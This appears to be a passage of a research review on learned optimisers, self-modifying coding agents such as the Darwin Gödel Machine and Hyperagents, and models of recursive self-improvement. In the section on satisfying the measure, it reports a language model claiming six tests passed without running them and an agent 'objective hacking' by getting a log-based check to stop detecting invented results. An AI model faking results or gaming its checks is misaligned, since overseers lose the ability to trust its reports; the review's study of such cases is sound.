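The outer loop improved the rule, since GREMLIN beat its untrained version on every task. But DQN, which people designed more than ten years ago, beat GREMLIN on all six tasks and Disco103 on four. Disco103's lead in Seaquest is also smaller than the variation between agents. DeepMind discovered Disco103 for different conditions, however. Gaspard's agents were small and received short lists of numbers instead of images, while DeepMind trained its Atari agents for 200 million steps. The results are therefore weak evidence about Disco103's published scores, but they show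 that it is not always better than older rules.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined the internal memory that the Disco103 rule keeps from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game with a ball and a paddle, Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Agents reached at least 80 per cent of the best possible improvement over random play across the whole range. When Luo erased the rule's memory after every update, they reached that level only with factors of 1 or more. The memory therefore helps the rule work with very small rewards.

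Luo also tested how well agents recover when the controls suddenly reverse. The apparent advantage of the learned rule, Disco103, over DQN came from a difference in how much past experience the two methods stored. Both train on stored experience, but DQN's store was set up to keep it for longer, so DQN continued to train on games with the old controls. In that comparison, Disco103's average normalised score after the switch was 0.52 higher than DQN's. When Luo gave both methods stores of the same size, DQN's score was 0.09 higher, and emptying the store at the switch increased that lead to 0.32.

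### Rules written as code

A learned rule can be a program instead of a neural network. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), each candidate is a program that defines the error an agent minimises, while the agent's network, optimiser and training loop stay the same. People can read such a program, which is hardly possible with the weights of a meta-network.

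*RLDISCOVER* (2026) also uses language models to evolve algorithms and reports a median gain of 39.8 per cent on 17 tasks over its own version of SAC, a standard algorithm. The gains vary a lot between tasks. The score of a running "cheetah" rose from 5,094 to 9,054, while that of a four-legged "ant" rose by 1.4 per cent, far less than the variation between runs. On a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, but the standard deviation was 1,875, so some runs probably still failed.

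It is hard to say which approach works best. As recently as 2025, Goldie, Wang and colleagues wrote in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that there was a severe lack of comparisons.

### Learned optimisers

DiscoRL's meta-network sets targets for an agent's outputs. In Gaspard's tests, Adam, a human-written optimiser, then turned those targets into weight changes. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set the size of each step. A learned optimiser replaces a human-written one like Adam and can train networks of any kind, including ones that classify images or predict text.

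The optimiser that Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues built in 2020 has two levels. A larger network looks at each block of weights as a whole, along with the training error and the error on data held back for checking. It passes information to a very small network, which runs separately for every single weight and outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*. The weight then changes by

e^*a* × *b*

so *b* gives the direction and *a* mainly sets the size. The outer loop improved this optimiser on about 6,000 training tasks. On average it did slightly better than Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, although the differences between tasks were large.

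As a final test, the researchers used the finished optimiser to train new learned optimisers from random weights. They compared this to a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer, becoming able to translate its own code.

### Ten optimisers that train one another

In that test, the trainer was already good and did not change. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) instead started with ten learned optimisers whose weights were all random, and used them to train one another.

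The experiment had three loops:

1. In the inner loop, a learned optimiser trains an ordinary network, such as an image classifier.
2. In the middle loop, another learned optimiser from the population adjusts the first one's weights so that it trains such networks better.
3. In the outer loop, a form of population-based training decides which optimisers survive and which of them train the others.

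About every three hours, the outer loop picked two optimisers at random and compared them on 100 tasks. It kept the better one's weights and its link to the optimiser training it. There was then a 50 per cent chance that it replaced that trainer with another chosen at random. There was also a 10 per cent chance that it changed the number of training steps the middle loop covered before each adjustment, choosing from 200, 300, 400 and 800.

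The comparison measured only how well an optimiser trained ordinary networks. An optimiser that was good at training other optimisers still had an advantage, because its students won more often and the link to it survived with them. But a bad trainer could survive for a while if it happened to be paired with a strong student.

The population ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, using 120 million core-hours. At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, as one would expect when random programs train other random programs. After some days they were about as good as Adam with one fixed learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster, and the final ones beat a much stronger baseline, Adam with its learning rate tuned separately for each task.

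The training of the optimisers themselves sped up. Metz, Freeman and colleagues attribute this to a positive feedback loop in which optimisers become better at training the population as they improve. This is plausible, but the paper reports no run in which Adam or another fixed optimiser trained the same population. Learning from random weights often starts slowly and then speeds up even if the trainer never changes, so such a run would have shown how much of the speed-up came from the feedback. The final comparison with Adam also used tasks of the same kind as those in training.

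### Why VeLO could not train itself

A year later, many of the same researchers built VeLO with far more computation, equivalent to about 4,000 months on a single TPU chip. They again used evolution strategies, but ran every training task to the end and judged the optimiser by the final error. This removes the short-horizon problem but requires a lot of computation.

On 83 small test tasks, VeLO needed no tuning and always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. On about half of them, it was more than four times as fast. It also usually beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, even when NAdamW was tuned with 1,000 trials per task.

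An optimiser this good might seem ready to train its own successor. Metz, Harrison and colleagues tried it on a series of harder and harder problems:

| What VeLO had to train | Result |
|---|---|
| Small optimisers for a single task, with slopes from evolution strategies | Matched or beat Adam in two cases out of three and diverged in the third |
| Small optimisers for a single task, with slopes from differentiation | Matched or beat Adam in every case, but less steadily |
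| A simple optimiser for four sets of images | Matched Adam with a tuned learning rate |
| An optimiser of VeLO's own design for the same images | Diverged; with four times as much data per step it was more stable but still behind well-tuned Adam |
| A full copy of VeLO, on about 4,000 machines | Diverged quickly |
| The older design from 2020, at the same scale | Kept improving |

They concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach" and gave two reasons. The first is that training an optimiser differs too much from the tasks on which VeLO learned. Those tasks included some learned optimisers, but evidently too few. The second is instability. The gradients in this kind of training are very noisy, and larger batches improved the results, which suggests that noise was part of the trouble. VeLO's design may add to the instability, since one network sets the weights of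 many smaller ones and a small error can spread to all of them. The older design lacks this feature, which would explain why VeLO could train it.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues also wrote that the optimisers from the 2020 and 2021 experiments had not been reliable enough to take over this kind of training entirely. That weakens the earlier result but doesn't contradict it. In 2021, ten optimisers improved together and selection could discard one that diverged, whereas in 2022 a single finished optimiser had to complete the job. A population of VeLO-like optimisers might have got further, but testing this at full scale would have been extremely expensive, and the researchers could not afford careful studies even with a single optimiser.

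### Learned optimisers in 2025 and 2026

VeLO also became unreliable after 200,000 training steps, used about twice as much memory as Adam, and sometimes did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of training, including reinforcement learning. The resources needed to produce it were another obstacle, and later work has concentrated on reducing them.

Moudgil and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, trained the small network that updates the weights separately from the part that schedules the size of the updates. They also modified the training tasks to make them more varied. They report that Celo beat VeLO and 15 human-designed optimisers, including Adam, on a range of unfamiliar tasks with a limited computing budget. However, *Celo2* (2026) reports that these lower-compute optimisers perform somewhat worse than VeLO, which it still calls the best learned optimiser so far for large tasks.

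Celo2 reportedly beats VeLO on large tasks after orders of magnitude less training. The largest task was training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, which is smaller than the models of four and nine billion weights in the post-training populations. The reduction in training would matter even more if optimisers trained one another, because every new generation would need its own training. If each generation took as much compute as VeLO, ten generations would take 40,000 TPU-months.

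## Can a selector find the agents that are best at improving themselves?

The selector for the ten learned optimisers did not directly test how well they trained one another. Programs that rewrite their own code raise the same problem, because the program with the best results may not write the best successor. In theory, a program could avoid this problem by accepting a rewrite only after proving that it helps.

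### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program on this principle and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. Its first version has two parts. One works on the task, for example with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the rewards and whatever people know about the environment. The goal is to maximise expected future reward:

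*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

where *t* is the present and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher *u* than leaving the software as it is. Once it finds such a pair, the machine makes the switch. The new code may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

This rule is stricter than it looks, because a machine that keeps its current software also keeps searching for rewrites. Suppose rewrite A is worth 105 points now, but waiting a week for rewrite B would be worth 110. Then the machine cannot validly prove that it should switch to A. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms, the available resources and the initial search method.

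The machine's weakness is that it must prove a rewrite is beneficial before making it. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computation must skip some good rewrites. A real machine must also skip every rewrite whose benefit it can't prove in the time it has.

For nearly all changes to modern software, nobody can prove in advance that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to a program that writes code with a language model. The tool may help the model or may confuse it, depending on the model's training and the task, and nobody can derive the answer from axioms. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore makes the change and then measures the result.

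### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The agents in this system are coding agents. Each consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its instructions, tools and working procedure. An agent "improves itself" by editing only this program, and the model's weights never change.

The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite files. It then repeats five steps 80 times:

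1. *Choose a parent* from an archive of earlier agents. The probability rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
2. *Propose a change.* The language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the benchmark and suggests one new feature.
3. *Edit.* The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
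4. *Test.* The child tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more on the SWE-bench benchmark, and the most promising agents get another 140.
5. *Store.* Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Population-based training overwrites weak agents, whereas this archive keeps them as possible parents. That mattered on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents modify existing Python software, because twice in the best agent's line of descent, a child scored lower than its parent.

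Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions, on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far makes every edit | 39.7% | 30.0% |
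| No archive; the latest agent makes every edit | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the first agent makes every edit is the best test of self-improvement. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, so more than half of the gain did not require a better editor. The remaining 10 or 11 points may come from improved agents making better edits. This is supported by the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51 per cent in the full system and 33 per cent when the first agent made every edit. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system, which averaged 40.7 per cent over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

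Luck also affected selection here. The best Polyglot agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used for selection, but only 30.7 per cent of the whole benchmark.

The best agents had learned to replace single lines or strings instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best one, which uses more computation per task. Some changes still helped after the researchers swapped the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. With the same model on Polyglot, the agent evolved on that benchmark scored 36.8 per cent, barely more than the first agent's 35.6 per cent.

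One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) examined a broader class of systems in which one agent designs others by trial and error, and concluded that the gains rarely justified the cost.

### Satisfying the measure without doing the task

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with a different goal, to evolve agents that avoided inventing tool calls. When given a very long history, the language model sometimes wrote an invented tool call and its result as plain text. In one case it wrote that six software tests had passed, although it had not run any. The researchers scored each agent on three tasks by checking its logs for such inventions.

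The system found ways to prevent the invented results, but the researchers also describe a case they call objective hacking, in which an agent optimised the score without solving the underlying problem. This can happen with a score based on logs because the score can rise either when an agent stops inventing results or when the check stops detecting them. An agent that can edit its own code has more ways to cause the second outcome than one that can change only its learning rate.

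### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at editing itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first released in October 2025, and found that it often does not hold. Their system evaluates an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

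FIRE PBT estimates an agent's promise from its own learning curve, while this method uses the results of the agents that descend from it. The quantity it aims for is clade metaproductivity, or CMP. When the system picks its final agent by true performance, the definition is

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′), over all *a*′ in the clade of *a*]

where *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves and the clade is the one that exists when the computing budget runs out. In words, it is the expected score of the best agent in that branch of the family tree, including *a* itself.

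Nobody can know this value in advance, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(*a*) = tests passed in the clade / all tests taken in the clade

Suppose seven agents have taken ten tests each. (The numbers are invented.) A and B are children of the first agent, R, and each has two children of its own:

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Tests passed in the clade | Estimated CMP |
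|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 3 of 10 | 30 of 70 | 43% |
| A | R | 7 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| A1 | A | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| A2 | A | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| B | R | 4 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| B2 | B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |

A selector that ranks agents by their own scores would pick A, whose two children both scored much lower than A. Ranking by estimated CMP puts B1 first and A fifth.

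The system doesn't simply take the top agent, because ten tests are weak evidence. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent and picks the agent with the highest draw. The numbers come from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1, with the parameters

τ(1 + passes in the clade) and τ(1 + failures in the clade)

τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. At τ = 1, the draws for B1 mostly fall between 0.45 and 0.72 and those for B between 0.41 and 0.59, so B's draw is often the higher one. With a quarter of the budget left, τ is 4 and the curves are about half as wide, so the choice depends less on chance.

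A second draw, based only on each agent's own test results, decides which agent to test next. Good agents are therefore tested more often and count for more in the clade's average, which brings it closer to the maximum in the definition. The system creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

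### How well does the estimate predict?

After the runs finished, Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared each agent's estimate with the best score among its descendants. They excluded the agent's own tests and the branch containing the best descendant from the estimate, so that it didn't include the result it was being compared with. They made the same comparison for the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another self-editing system. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that SICA picks its best agent to make the next edit.

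| Correlation with the best descendant's score | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. The clade estimate predicts better in every column, although its unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small. Each system also seems to have been evaluated on its own family tree, so differences between the trees may explain some of the gap.

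The estimate measures how well the agents in a clade perform rather than how much they improve. Suppose one agent scores 70 per cent and its children score 65, while another scores 20 per cent and its children score 50. The second agent's children gain 30 points and the first agent's lose five, yet the first clade has the higher estimate. This suits a search for the best final agent, but it does not identify the agent that is best at making improvements. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) comes closer, because it scores an improvement procedure by the average change in performance across its recent descendants.

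*Beyond the Node* (2026) criticises the estimate for giving children and distant descendants equal weight, even though an ancestor has less influence on each later generation. Its proposed search method reduces a descendant's weight with every generation. At a factor of 0.5, a grandchild would count a quarter as much as the agent itself.

### Results, and a theorem with conditions

All three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests:

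| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32, a difference too small to show that the new selection rule finds better agents. The time saving is much larger, but at least part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which doesn't depend on ranking agents by their clades.

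In a longer run with 8,000 tests on the full 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On tasks from a related collection not used in the search, the evolved agent solved 40.1 per cent, up from 34.8 per cent for the first agent. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6 per cent with the same language model.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that

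- only the final agent's performance counts,
- an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before,
- searching for proofs costs nothing,
- every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

Schmidhuber's original machine has only one life, and its proof searches use up its own resources, so the theorem concerns a much easier version of the problem. The theorem also requires the true CMP, while the real system estimates it from a few hundred tests. It therefore supports CMP as a target but doesn't guarantee how close the system gets to it.

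### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, better coding can lead to better self-editing because both are programming. An agent that evolved to write better poems would have no such advantage. The system also uses a handwritten procedure to choose what an agent should change next, and the agents cannot edit that procedure.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the two jobs into one editable program. A task agent does the work and a meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The archive works as before. The researchers ran the system for 100 iterations on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians of five runs, on test tasks kept out of the search:

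| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent frozen | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than the version with a frozen meta agent on both tasks, which is evidence that its agents became better at making improvements. The full system did not differ significantly from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, so it seems to have found on its own roughly what a person could have added.

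The zeros in the paper task are misleading, though. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the first agent failed only because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so most of the rise to 0.71 could come from fixing the format.

### Does the ability to improve transfer?

To measure the meta agent separately, the researchers froze it and let it create up to *k* new task agents. The measure is

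improvement@*k* = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

where validation tasks determine which new agent counts as the best. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of separation, and also suggests reporting the improvement against the computation used. Improvement@*k* counts attempts instead, so a meta agent pays no penalty for using more computation per attempt.

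Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents that had evolved on papers and robots and gave them 50 attempts at a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems:

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.00 |
| First | Evolved | 0.10 |
| Evolved | First | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. It had gained, among other things, code to track scores across generations and a memory for its own notes. In one note, it recorded that an agent had become too harsh in judging papers and suggested combining that agent's critical reasoning with another's better balance.

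This is the most direct evidence that selection can produce better improvers, but formatting again complicates it. The starting agents scored zero because they did not answer in the required format, so a meta agent that had learned to check for this would raise scores a great deal at once. In another experiment, the system started with a working grader designed by people, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent over 200 iterations. The gain was much smaller without a formatting problem to fix, although a good grader also leaves less room for improvement.

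The head start also mattered less in longer runs. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved agents reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### RSI-Opt

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) applies the same idea to training a neural network, which is not the main task of any of the systems above. A language-model agent watches a small network train and can rewrite the optimiser's code at up to 20 points during the run. Unlike the learned optimisers that trained one another, the agent never trains the model it runs on.

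What evolves is the material the agent starts with: a prompt, a playbook of written advice, a library of code and a timetable for its decisions. Between runs, a meta-agent reads the results and revises this material. It picks a version to revise with a probability proportional to

sigmoid(λ(*s* − median score)) / (1 + number of children)

where *s* is the version's score, λ sets how strongly scores matter, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A version at the median with no children gets a weight of 0.5. A strong version with a sigmoid value of 0.9 and two children gets 0.3.

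Claude Opus 5.5 acted as both agent and meta-agent during evolution, which produced 20 new versions over five generations. Lu and colleagues then gave the selected version to three language models and compared each with the same model using a fixed prompt. They tested three training tasks from the evolution phase and six others:

| Language model | Familiar tasks: fixed prompt | Familiar tasks: evolved | New tasks: fixed prompt | New tasks: evolved |
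|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | 14.1 | −0.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6.1 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

Each score is the number of standard deviations by which a result beats an ordinary training recipe, so small gains can look large. On a small language model, for instance, the evolved material helped Opus reduce the error from 4.332 to 4.307, or by 0.6 per cent. This adds about three points to the task's score because the standard deviation with the ordinary recipe was only 0.008.

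The evolved material helped both GPT models on new tasks. Opus, which had written it, did better with it on four of the six tasks but slightly worse overall. Neither GPT model with the material matched Opus without it, so the material may mainly have passed on things that Opus could already work out.

Further evolution also made the material more specialised. On three of the new tasks, which resembled the familiar ones, Opus scored 8.7 with the fixed prompt, 9.8 after one generation and 8.2 with the final version. Its score on the familiar tasks rose at every stage measured, and the final playbook contained more recipes for them. Stopping after the agent's first change worked about as well on the familiar tasks as letting it make all 20 decisions.

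Lu and colleagues did not compare their system with 20 independent revisions of the original prompt, so we can't tell from the results whether building on earlier versions helped. The meta-agent's instructions also stayed the same throughout, as they did in the frozen-improver versions of the earlier systems.

### Which parts can change?

| System | What the system improves | What stays fixed or comes from people |
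|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any part of its software, if it finds a proof | Hardware, axioms and the definition of reward |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' tools, prompts and working procedures | Language model, benchmark, archive, choice of parents and the procedure for proposing changes |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same kinds of code | Language models, benchmark, clade estimate and sampling rules |
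| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Language models, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| RSI-Opt | Prompt, playbook, code library and timing of decisions | Language models, the meta-agent's instructions, scoring and the choice of parents |

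## Would a better learner keep getting better at learning?

An agent that has become better at improving other agents may keep that advantage without building on it, or it may use the advantage to become even better at improving agents, as recursive self-improvement requires.

### Four ways to speed up

Let *k* be a learner's progress per period, starting at 1. In the first row below, a better configuration immediately raises *k* to 1.5, where it stays. In the other rows, *k* changes after every period.

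| Change in *k* | *k* in period 10 | Total progress after 10 periods | *k* in period 50 | Total progress after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised once, to 1.5 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 75 |
| Raised by 0.1 each period | 1.9 | 14.5 | 5.9 | 172.5 |
| Raised by 10% each period | 2.4 | 15.9 | 107 | 1,164 |
| Raised by ever-halving amounts, towards 2 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 98 |

After ten periods, the learner in the last row is ahead, although its improvement has almost stopped. The learner that compounds at 10 per cent does not overtake it until period 13. The other three totals differ by less than 10 per cent, which could easily be noise between repeated runs. A short experiment can therefore show that learning has become faster, but not whether it will keep getting faster.

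### An equation for compounding

The continuous version is

d*k*/d*t* = *c* × *k*^*p*

where *c* sets the overall pace and *p* determines how strongly the present speed affects its own growth. With *k* = 1 at the start and *c* = 0.1, the results are:

| *p* | *k* at time 10 | *k* at time 50 | Time for the first doubling | Time for the second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
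| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | infinite | – | 5.0 | 2.5 |

If *p* is below 1, the learner keeps speeding up, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At *p* = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At *p* = 2, the doublings take 5, 2.5, 1.25 periods and so on, adding up to 10, so the formula gives an infinite speed at time 10. The one-time gain in the first table corresponds to a *c* that drops to zero after the first step. The gains that keep halving need a different equation, one with an upper limit.

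In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies an equation of the same form for an AI system's capability. He doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, since something would stop the real process first. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, for example if *k* × log *k* replaces *k*^*p*.

Ord particularly emphasizes the generation time, which is how long it takes to build a new version, test it and put it to work on the next one. If generation time has a fixed minimum, growth cannot reach infinity at any finite date, however large each improvement is. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about two weeks for 80 rounds, or roughly four hours per round, and much of that went into running tests, which a cleverer editor does not speed up.

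### Better tools, harder problems

The value of *p* depends on two opposing effects. Better tools speed up the search for further improvements, but the easiest improvements tend to come first. For AlphaGo, the second effect seems to have been stronger, since later rounds of tuning added less.

Ord discusses an economic model that makes the balance explicit. Here the quantity that grows is the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed amount of hardware, and the exponent is

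*p* = 1 + λ − β

λ is at most 1 and measures how much extra researchers help, given that they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *p* is 1.2 and growth explodes. If β is 0.9 instead, *p* is 0.8 and every doubling takes longer than the last. (The numbers are invented.) Nobody can tell which side of 1 a system is on just by knowing that its tools have improved.

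*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, works through a simple version of the same conflict. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. The paper considers the case where both rise in proportion to intelligence. A system twice as intelligent then applies twice the effort to a problem twice as hard, so its intelligence grows by the same amount in every period.

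Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns the balance into a ratio:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and σ is 0.4. If half of the benefit survives, *R* is 0.75. If 80 per cent survives, *R* is 1.2, even though the AI is no more capable.

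In Burtsev's basic model, more computation or more staff speeds up progress without changing *R*. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that improvements are compounding, and a system whose *R* has just passed 1 may look like one that is only progressing well. Compounding can also be temporary. As a line of research approaches its limits, σ rises and *R* falls back below 1.

Sharing can also raise *R*. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. Together they reach 1.1, so gains compound across the pair, although neither could sustain this alone. The same arithmetic might apply to a population of agents that pass on improvements to their own search methods. In population-based training, however, agents pass on weights and settings, which do not improve the selector.

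### The layer that stays fixed

In population-based training, people choose the multipliers of 0.8 and 1.2, the share of agents to replace, the interval between selections and the fitness measure. Finding an excellent learning rate changes none of these, so the agents learn faster but the search for better settings works exactly as it did before.

Selection could also act on some of these choices. Each agent could carry its own multiplier as one more hyperparameter, and agents with useful multipliers would tend to have successful descendants, but someone would still have to decide how the multipliers change. The fitness measure is a harder case because if agents could choose the measure used to compare them, selection would favour whichever measure gave the highest numbers, whether or not the agents had improved.

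A second selector could adjust the first one's rules, but it would need rules too. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that such a layer "merely shifts the issue upward". Letting the improver edit itself avoids an endless stack of selectors, but their main experiments kept parent selection and scoring fixed.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, measured what an added layer achieves. In their system, a language model changes its own training data, its weights and the program around it. A scheduler decides which kind of change comes next and rewrites the instructions for proposing changes. After each complete round, which they call a term, a further agent revises the scheduler's policy. They let the system improve once and then continued from the result in two ways, either with the original improver or with the rewritten one. Both had the same budget in each term:

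| Average over four benchmarks | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 2 | 4.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Total gain over five terms | 20.7 points | 26.2 points |
| First term with a gain of 1.5 points or less | 4 | 5 |

The rewritten improver was better in term 2 and still better in term 5, but its gains also shrank. In this experiment, the extra layer delayed the point where gains stopped by only one term.

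Some shrinkage in the gains is inevitable, because no score can exceed 100. In a related experiment with six leading language models, the average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3 over three terms, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The share of remaining errors removed each term also fell, from 37 per cent to 22 and then 12, so the limit on scores cannot be the whole explanation. The errors that were left may have been harder to fix, or the improver may have run out of useful changes.

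### What each layer costs

Each new layer also needs results from the one below before it can learn anything. Suppose that one training run takes a day on one machine and that every added selector compares 20 versions of the layer below, in five rounds of four:

| What runs | Machine-days | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 1 day |
| A population of 40 | 40 | 1 day |
| A selector that adjusts the population's rules | 800 | 5 days |
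| A selector that adjusts that selector's rules | 16,000 | 25 days |

The population itself adds no waiting time because its agents change during training, but the layers above it have to wait for whole populations to finish. Chebykin and colleagues avoided much of this waiting by lengthening the selection interval during a single run, but they had to write the rule for lengthening it themselves.

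The top layer also gets very few trials. In the experiment with ten optimisers that trained one another, Metz and colleagues had time for only about 80 comparisons in ten days. On average, about eight of them would have changed the length of the training stretches, and eight noisy trials are too few to learn much about a setting.

### What would show compounding?

Suppose that a first search takes 100 processor-days to reach a certain gain, and a second search, run with the products of the first, takes 80. A third search could then turn out in three ways:

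| | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Shrinking gains | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| Compounding gains | 100 | 80 | 64 |

Two searches are not enough to distinguish these cases. Good evidence that the gains compound requires a third search that is faster again by a similar proportion.

A fair comparison also requires giving every search the same computing budget, including what the improver itself uses, and new tasks of similar difficulty. On the old tasks, an improver might look too good because it can reuse earlier solutions, or too bad because only hard problems are left. The underlying language model should stay the same, since a better model could account for the gain. A control search should use the original improver from the same starting point.

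*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE² that comes close to this design. It rewrites the program of an AI research agent and keeps a rewrite if the agent then does better on a set of research tasks. In the first run, an agent that people had developed over two years proposed the rewrites, and the system tried 99 of them over eight days and kept seven. The researchers then ran what they called an ignition test, in which they put the best agent from the first half of that run in charge of rewriting.

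The new agent and the human-designed one each directed three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. On average, the runs ended at 0.780 with the new agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The new agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40. But Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because three runs each are too few.

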